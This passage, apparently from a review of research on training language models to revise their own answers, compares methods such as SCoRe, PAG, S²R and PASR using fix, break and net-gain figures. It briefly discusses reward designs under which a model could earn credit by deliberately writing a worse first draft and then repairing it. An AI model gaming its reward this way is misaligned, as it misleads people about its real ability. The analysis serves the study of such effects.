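They build the examples to prevent both needless revision and failure to correct wrong answers. For each problem, they sample five answers from the model and judge the problem's difficulty by their accuracy. The example for an easy problem has one right solution and a check that accepts it. The example for a harder problem has up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejects it, before the right one. Training raises the probability of the checks and the final solution but not of the wrong attempts.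 Unlike the mixed data in STaR and Pair-SFT, each example includes a check that explains why the answer changes or stays the same.

Ma, Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of checks, both written by GPT-4. A check can solve the problem again and compare results, as in PAG's example, or it can test the given answer another way, such as by working backwards from it. The figures are for the first check in each response on the MATH test.

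| Model | Type of check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Solves again | 91.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Tests the answer | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Solves again | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tests the answer | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Ma, Wang and colleagues chose checks that test the answer, because solving the problem again is biased towards accepting it. This choice has a drawback when most first answers are right. At 80% first-attempt accuracy, these checks would lead Qwen to find errors on an extra 2.3% of all problems but to reject right answers on an extra 6.7%. Whether that improves accuracy overall depends on how often the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one after rejecting it.

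The reinforcement learning experiments used two kinds of reward. One gives the whole response +1 if its last solution is right and −1 otherwise. The other scores every solution and every check separately, and compares each step only with steps that follow the same history of successes and failures. A second solution written after a detected error is therefore compared only with others in the same position.

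Supervised examples alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.4% with separate rewards or 84.4% with the single reward. The large first gain is weak evidence of better self-correction, because the starting point was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The developers' instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. After either kind of reinforcement learning, the model corrected more of its wrong answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong ones.

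S²R's success with a single reward is surprising, because PAG's check approved everything when training rewarded only the final output. S²R's model had already learned from thousands of examples to reject wrong answers, and a KL penalty kept it close to that starting point. PAG started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and used no such penalty. Either difference could explain the result, and neither paper isolates the cause. Still, S²R shows that a single shared reward does not always ruin the check.

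After training, the models made more attempts on harder problems and fewer on easier ones. The single reward worked better on average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the two were practically equal for Qwen2-7B.

### PASR: revising before the answer is complete

Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, let the model revise while it is still reasoning. In their method, PASR (proactive self-refinement), the model can insert a marked passage at any point to correct or extend what it has written, then continue. It can do this several times or not at all. PASR has no exact equivalent of fixes and breaks because there is no complete first attempt.

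Each refinement is judged against the model's average accuracy when it answers the same question several times without refining. A judge model scores each answer between 0 and 1. The refined answer receives +1 if it beats the average by more than a small margin, −1 if it falls short by more than that margin, and −0.5 if it lies in between. This reward is added to those for accuracy and format.

The penalty of 0.5 is meant to discourage needless refinement. If an answer without refinement receives 0, and refining never makes an answer worse, this part of the reward favors refining only when it helps more than one time in three. But the published formula gives no separate value for answers without refinement. If the formula applies to them too, skipping a useless refinement does not avoid the penalty.

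Comparing with separate answers also removes the incentive, which SCoRe's bonus can create under shared credit, to write a bad draft and then repair it, because the draft is not the standard of comparison. But beating the average of the separate answers does not mean that the refinement caused the improvement. If the model normally gets a question right half the time, every right answer beats the average and earns +1, even if the refinement changed nothing that mattered.

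Two ablations with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the details of the comparison matter. The full method averaged 61.7% on ten tests. Using a single unrefined answer as the standard, instead of an average, lowered the score to 57.2%. Giving a bonus for every refinement, useful or not, lowered it to 56.2% and led the model to refine its answers needlessly.

The model had averaged 55.9% before training. Two of the ten tests, MMLU and a summarization task, account for 4.7 of the 5.8 points gained. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 73.6% on MATH and stayed at 88.8% on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B improved more, from 60.9% to 69.1%, and used 41.6% fewer tokens.

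Han and colleagues also report that PASR corrected 235 of the 267 wrong answers the original model gave in a sample of 384 questions. If PASR also kept the right answers right, accuracy would have risen from 30% to about 92%. That is a far larger gain than on any of the ten tests, so the sample is a poor guide to how often the method corrects mistakes. Most of the 2,678 training refinements they classified added missing information or brought the response back to the task. Correcting errors was less common, probably because the training data consisted of general instructions instead of problems with definite answers.

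### What the methods need and how they can fail

All five methods need a way to score answers during training, but only "try again" training also relies on an outside signal once the model is in use. If such a signal is available, as with programs that have tests, the model does not have to detect its own errors, which is the hardest part of the task. Otherwise, how well the model checks its own answers limits what revision can achieve.

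| Method | What training needs | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | Known answers for scoring attempts and checks | Revision of answers that the check accepts | The check misses errors, or approves or rejects everything if credit is wrong |
| "Try again" | Known answers, and a signal of failure in later use | Changes to right answers; repeated wrong answers | The model guesses something new without reasoning better |
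| Octopus | Known answers, a larger model for the first examples, and problems the model sometimes solves | A shortage of corrections to learn from | The model solves the problem afresh without finding its mistake |
| S²R | Known answers and several thousand examples with checks by a stronger model | Extra attempts on easy problems; stopping too early on hard ones | The model learns checks that reject too many right answers |
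| PASR | A judge model and extra answers without refinement | Rewards for repairing a deliberately bad draft | A lucky answer earns credit for a refinement that did nothing |

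## Do the trained models really revise?

A model can score higher on its second attempt without having learned to correct mistakes. It may only have stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, or its first attempts may have become worse. The second prompt may also lead it to solve the problem more carefully, regardless of what the first attempt contained. The evidence for real revision is strong if the trained model corrects more of its wrong answers than it did before training, its first attempts are as good as those of a model trained to answer once, and its second attempts are more accurate than fresh answers produced with the same amount of compute.

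### The problems behind SCoRe's results

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 points on HumanEval. Each figure is the difference between the net gain before training and the net gain after. The table gives the results as numbers of problems, out of 500 for MATH and 164 for HumanEval.

| Test and model | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain |
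|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 263 (52.6%) | 207 (41.4%) | 23 | 79 | −56 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 300 (60.0%) | 322 (64.4%) | 29 | 7 | +22 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 88 (53.7%) | 93 (56.7%) | 13 | 8 | +5 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 86 (52.4%) | 106 (64.6%) | 25 | 5 | +20 |

On MATH, the net gain rose by 78 problems, or 15.6 points. The trained model broke 72 fewer right answers, which accounts for 14.4 points, and fixed 6 more wrong ones, which accounts for the other 1.2. The untrained model could have gained 11.2 of the 15.6 points by repeating every first answer.

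Still, the SCoRe model learned more than to change its answers less often. If the untrained model had made fewer changes without choosing any better which answers to change, its fixes and breaks would have fallen in proportion, leaving about 2 fixes for 7 breaks. The SCoRe model made 29 fixes and 7 breaks. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

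Whether the SCoRe model became better at repairing mistakes is less clear. It repaired 29 of its 200 wrong first answers (14.5%), while the untrained model repaired 23 of 237 (9.7%, which Kumar and colleagues give as 9.5%). Two models equally good at repairing mistakes would differ by at least this much about one time in eight. However, training had improved the SCoRe model's first attempts, so the problems it still got wrong were probably harder than those the untrained model got wrong.

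HumanEval gives better evidence of repair. The number of wrong programs the model fixed rose from 13 to 25, and the number of correct programs it broke fell from 8 to 5, so most of the improvement came from fixing more programs. The share of wrong programs it fixed rose from 17% to 32%, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time.

The prompts may help explain why only the second attempt improved. During training, the model saw three worked examples before writing its first program, but on HumanEval it saw none. The instruction for the second attempt was the same in both cases, so the second attempt resembled training more closely than the first did. Testing a model trained only on first attempts would show how much ordinary training can raise HumanEval accuracy, but Kumar and colleagues made that comparison only on MATH.

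### What can count as a fix

Some of the published corrections are clear repairs. One HumanEval task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it (such as "bda" for "abd"), appears inside another word. The first program searches only for endings of the word. The second adds the missing letters after each ending, which produces the rotations, and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. Another task is to count the even and odd digits of a number. The first program fails on the minus sign of a negative number, and the second removes the sign before counting.

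The mathematics examples are more ambiguous. In one, the model adds two vectors incorrectly, then writes out an extra line of the calculation on its second attempt and gets the sum right. Kumar and colleagues note that the trained model tends to show more steps when it revises. The extra steps make a correct answer more likely, but the model could add them without having found a mistake.

A model can also correct its answer without sound reasoning. In one example, it must find the smallest possible size of a polynomial's second coefficient, given that the roots are distinct integers whose product is 33 or −33. On its second attempt, the model gets the right answer, 14, from the roots −11, 1 and 3. It then tries to show that larger sets of roots give larger coefficients, but it uses sets that break the problem's rules, such as −11, −3, −1, 1 and 3, whose product is −99. The answer checker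 still counts this as a correction because it checks only the final answer.

Other apparent corrections may change only the format. A checker must first find the final answer in a response, and it marks the response wrong if it cannot. If the second response gives the same answer in a readable form, the checker records a fix. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates such cases by dividing the change in accuracy into one part for content and two for format. One way to write this is

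net gain = (fixes − breaks, where both answers are readable) + (unreadable to right) − (right to unreadable)

The paper finds that format accounts for most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters. It provisionally reports the same for a model with about 55 billion active parameters. The evidence comes from six checks, including rewording the prompts and repeating the experiment on other model families. One check follows an earlier paper's procedure exactly and fails to reproduce the gain that paper reported.

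That work examines self-correction as a way of using a model, not SCoRe's training, so its result may not apply to SCoRe. The same division would still work for any model that always revises, but the SCoRe and CoCoS papers do not report it. On MATH, SCoRe's prompts specify the same answer format for both attempts, which reduces the risk, but repeating the format in the second prompt gives the model an extra reminder.

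### How lower first scores enlarge the net gain

A method can seem better at revising just because its first answers are worse. *MM-ReCoder*'s failed training run with a small bonus, in which many first programs no longer executed, is an extreme case. The effect also appears in ordinary comparisons.

In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, SCoRe and plain two-attempt training gave Qwen2.5-1.5B almost the same final accuracy on MATH. For Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe's average net gain on four tests was 1.5 points larger than that of plain training, but 1.0 point of that difference arose because SCoRe's first attempts were less accurate.

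The individual tests show this more clearly. MinervaMath contains university-level science and mathematics problems. AIME is a 15-problem mathematics contest, and each yearly test set combines that year's two versions.

| Test (Qwen2.5-7B) | Plain training, first → final | SCoRe, first → final | SCoRe's lead in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.0% → 81.2% | 79.5% → 81.5% | +0.3 |
| MinervaMath | 35.3% → 35.4% | 36.7% → 37.7% | +2.3 |
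| AIME 2024 | 15.8% → 17.3% | 13.1% → 16.6% | −0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.9% → 13.8% | 10.0% → 14.0% | +0.2 |

On AIME 2024, SCoRe had a larger net gain than plain training (3.5 points compared with 1.5), but its final answers were less accurate. Its small lead in average final accuracy comes almost entirely from MinervaMath, where its first answers were already 1.4 points better.

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* reports an even clearer case. After reinforcement learning on second attempts alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a net gain of 13.6 points on ODEX, by far the largest for that model and test. But its first-attempt accuracy had fallen to 10.9%, about half that of the starting model, and its second attempt reached only 24.6%, lower than the 25.7% scored by a supervised model that hardly ever revised.

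A better comparison is between the final answers of a two-attempt model and the first answers of a model trained to answer once. On this measure, SCoRe was ahead by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.8 for Llama 3 8B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-7B in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and by 2.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash in Kumar and colleagues' own results. The gain is nearly the same across four models from three developers, which supports two-attempt training more strongly than any single run does.

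However, the benefit does not seem to depend on SCoRe's special features. Plain two-attempt training gave corresponding leads of 2.4, 3.0 and 2.2 points. Jiang and colleagues may not have tested SCoRe's features fairly, since they used a much smaller progress bonus and apparently no KL penalty. They wrote their own implementation because the original code was not public, and chose the version of each trained model that did best in validation.

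### Can the models tell when they are wrong?

Jiang and colleagues also prompted their SCoRe models to classify their own MATH solutions as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B identified 0.4% of its wrong answers as wrong, down from 4.4% before training. The 7B model identified 15.2%, up from 14.3%. These results suggest that SCoRe did not teach either model to recognize its mistakes.

But SCoRe trained the models to rewrite solutions, not to give verdicts on them. The 1.5B model confirmed only 14.3% of its right answers, so most of its replies probably contained no usable verdict. If it had guessed "right" or "wrong" at random, the two percentages would have added up to about 100, but they add up to less than 15. The 0.4% therefore reflects how the model responded to an unfamiliar request more than its ability to detect errors.

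The 7B model's failure to catch most of its mistakes is harder to dismiss, because it confirmed 74.6% of its right answers and so often gave a usable verdict. Revising still raised its accuracy by an average of 2.6 points. A model can improve an answer without being able to identify it as wrong, for instance by solving the problem again and keeping the new result when its solution seems more convincing. The published SCoRe transcripts fit this account, since the second attempts give a new solution without pointing to an error in the old one.

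### Revisions and fresh answers

If a user can generate only two answers to each problem, two independent answers are little better than one unless the user has a way to choose between them, because a majority vote ties whenever they disagree. Revision is therefore more useful than voting in this case if it produces any net gain. Voting becomes a serious alternative when the user can generate more answers.

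Kumar and colleagues compared independent sampling with revision on MATH, using 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model instead wrote 16 independent solutions and revised each once, accuracy rose by 10.5 points.

Jiang and colleagues report a larger advantage for PAG. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with 8 solutions and one round of correction than with 64 independent solutions. They call this a fourfold saving, counting each correction round as 8 more solutions. PAG also writes a check for each solution but revises only about 30% of the solutions, so it would produce about 18 texts, and the saving would still be more than threefold. However, voting usually improves more slowly as the number of answers grows, so a small lead in accuracy can correspond to a large saving.

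Revising takes more computation and time than writing the same number of independent solutions, because the model has to read its first attempt before it writes the second and can't write both at once. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, the independent solutions also appear to come from the SCoRe model. Its first attempts were 1.8 points less accurate than those of the model trained to answer once, so voting among that model's solutions might have closed part of the gap. PAG does not have this problem, because its first attempts were slightly better than those of the corresponding single-attempt model.

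PAG's advantage over voting may come partly from judging answers rather than revising them. Jiang and colleagues had the trained model write several independent answers and keep the one it rated most likely to be correct. This method, which involves no revision, beat majority voting by about 1 point on MATH and 1.5 points on AIME 2024. They did not compare it with revision using the same amount of compute.

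None of these comparisons shows whether the second attempt uses the first. One could test this by replacing the model's first solution with an unrelated one, or removing it, while keeping the instruction. If the second attempts were just as accurate, the model would be solving the problem from scratch. Kumar and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and the CoCoS researchers do not report such a test.

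*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) comes close to testing this, using code models with no special training in revision. Models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters had up to eight tries at a programming task. In one condition, they started afresh each time, without seeing earlier programs. In others, they saw their failed program along with real or uninformative feedback. Starting afresh worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as the best alternative for the largest.

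Showing models their failed program with uninformative feedback lowered the success rate by 6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion. Replacing that feedback with real test results added between 0 and 2.6 points, none of it statistically significant. At 7 billion parameters, having the model reflect on its failure raised the success rate by 0.8 points, which was also not significant, and required 2.5 times as much output. Training small models to revise therefore has to make up for the harm from seeing a failed program before it can improve the success rate.

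A request to try again can also be a misleading control. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) compared giving small models a generated hint with telling them only that their answer was wrong. The message alone brought small, inconsistent gains, some of which came from incidental changes of answer. On a yes-or-no question, such a message practically reveals the correct answer.

### Keeping part of a failed attempt

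A model can use part of its first attempt without reading all of it. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut off Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and had the model write 16 new continuations from each. Continuations from early points often reached the right answer, but at some point the success rate fell sharply and stayed low. The attempt was still useful up to that point, but keeping more of it made recovery less likely.

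UPTURN, the method of Jeon and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged. One small network estimates which solutions are wrong, and another chooses where to cut them. The program then adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely.", and the model continues. When Jeon and colleagues inserted instructions into the model's reasoning instead, the success rate stayed close to that of continuing with no instruction. The same words worked much better in a new user message.

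Qwen3-4B found at least one right answer on 70.0% of AIME 2026 problems with 16 solutions per problem and at most one correction of each, compared with 43.3% with 32 fresh solutions. The request to be concise during correction may account for part of the difference. Each solution has a length limit, and UPTURN corrects every solution that lacks a readable answer, so some of the rescued solutions may have contained no mistake and only run out of space. Making the same request at the start of a fresh attempt would help separate the effect of concision from that of revision.

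Jeon and colleagues also used SCoRe as a comparison method on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SCoRe found at least one right answer about as often as Reflexion, in which an untrained model writes a reflection on its failure and starts again, but its average accuracy was lower. Many of its rewrites broke off unfinished. A length limit hurts a method that rewrites the whole solution more than one that keeps part of it, so these results are weak evidence of how well SCoRe would do with a longer limit.

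### More than two attempts

A model that has learned a general skill of revision should be able to use it more than once. Kumar and colleagues tested this by asking for up to ten attempts at each MATH problem. The SCoRe model improved slightly after its second attempt and then leveled off. The Pair-SFT model did not improve after its second attempt, and the untrained model never did better than on its first attempt.

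The SCoRe paper suggests that performance leveled off because repeated revision produces answers unlike those the model saw in training. The model had practiced revising only first attempts, but by its fifth attempt it was working on solutions it had already revised several times. The paper cites infrastructural reasons for not training with more than two attempts.

Jiang and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts for models trained with PAG, SCoRe and plain two-attempt training, and found similarly modest gains. PAG stayed ahead throughout. CoCoS improved steadily over several attempts on MBPP, and breaks became rarer as the attempts continued, so later revisions did not undo earlier ones.

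*MM-ReCoder* gives the most detailed figures, from the ChartMimic benchmark. The last two columns compare each attempt with the one before it.

| Attempt | Programs that run | Score | Average change on charts rendered both times | Improved charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 83.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 96.5% | 84.8 | +0.30 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 85.3 | +0.12 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 86.5 | +0.10 | 2.6% |
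| 5 | 98.3% | 86.4 | −0.12 | 2.4% |

The score rose by 1.3 points between the first and second attempts, but charts that had already rendered improved by only 0.30 on average, so most of the increase must have come from programs that had failed to run. Repairing a crash is real revision, but it is easier than improving a working chart because the error message shows that something is wrong and often where.

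These second attempts scored only 0.5 points higher than the single-attempt model's programs. The difference was larger on Plot2Code, another set of charts, where 89.4% of the single-attempt model's programs passed, compared with 97.7% of the two-attempt model's after one revision.

Diminishing returns also occur without revision. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, about half of the possible improvement came within the first two tries, and almost none remained by the seventh. Gains that level off therefore do not show that a model has failed to learn to revise.

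### Does the skill carry over to new tasks?

SCoRe's result on HumanEval suggests some transfer, since its programming model was trained only on MBPP. The CoCoS researchers trained three smaller models on the same problems and tested each on HumanEval and on ODEX's 439 problems. The table gives fixes and breaks as numbers of problems.

| Model and test | First → second attempt | Fixes | Breaks | Share of wrong programs repaired |
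|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HumanEval | 29.3% → 32.3% | 5 | 0 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ODEX | 23.0% → 28.9% | 26 | 0 | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HumanEval | 34.1% → 39.6% | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ODEX | 23.2% → 25.1% | 10 | 2 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, HumanEval | 22.6% → 25.0% | 5 | 1 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, ODEX | 26.2% → 31.4% | 26 | 3 | 8% |

Revision helped in all six cases, and the models almost never broke a working program. First attempts were also better than those of the starting models, except for DeepSeek-Coder on ODEX, where accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.2%. The gains between attempts therefore did not come from weakened first attempts.

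The ability to repair programs transferred less well than the restraint. On MBPP, Qwen repaired 20% of its wrong programs and DeepSeek-Coder repaired 25%, but on the new tests both repaired between 4% and 8%. Llama repaired only 8% on MBPP, about the same share on HumanEval, and a smaller share on ODEX.

Some supervised alternatives repaired more programs but also broke more. With Qwen on HumanEval, Self-Corrector fixed 6.1% of problems and broke 3.7%, while CoCoS fixed 3.0% and broke none. On ODEX, both methods had a net gain of 5.9 points, but CoCoS reached 28.9% and Self-Corrector 27.1% because CoCoS started from better first attempts.

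The models did not depend on the exact wording of the instruction. When the CoCoS researchers replaced it with five rephrased versions on MBPP, second-attempt accuracy fell by an average of only 0.8 points.

### Replies in defense of self-correction

Defenders can reasonably argue that reducing breaks is as much an achievement as adding fixes. A reviewer also has to know what to leave alone, and a model that makes 29 fixes and 7 breaks is more useful than one that makes 23 and 79. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) supports this view. On MATH and GSM8K, some methods corrected themselves often but ended with lower accuracy than methods that did so less. The paper attributes this to forced corrections and concludes that a model must also learn when not to revise.

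This reply justifies counting breaks, but SCoRe's small increase in fixes on MATH is still a weakness. Learning to leave right answers alone makes a second attempt safe, but the attempt is worth the extra compute only if the model also corrects mistakes.

Another reply is that voting works only when answers are easy to compare. Two solutions to a mathematics problem agree if they end in the same number, but two working programs can contain different code, and no simple vote can combine two charts or two essays. There are fewer alternatives to revision on such tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds that even models not trained to self-correct benefit from revising in several settings, most consistently on tasks with explicit constraints that the models can check. However, its experiments compare revision with a single answer, not with repeated sampling, so they do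 not show that revising is the best use of a second attempt.

Defenders can also point out that most of the negative evidence comes from small models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* found that seeing a failed program clearly hurt models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but it found no clear disadvantage at 7 billion. Jiang and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters and left models of 32 or 70 billion, and models that reason at length, to future work.

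*MM-ReCoder*'s comparison with larger models shows that size alone does not guarantee better revision. Without training for this task, GPT-4o improved 22.4% of charts on its second attempt and made 12.0% worse. Qwen3-VL-235B improved 13.4% and made 13.5% worse. The trained 7-billion-parameter model changed far fewer charts, improving 7.3% and making 4.5% worse. On charts that rendered both times, its score rose by an average of 0.30 points, while Qwen's fell by 0.26 and GPT-4o's rose by 0.85.
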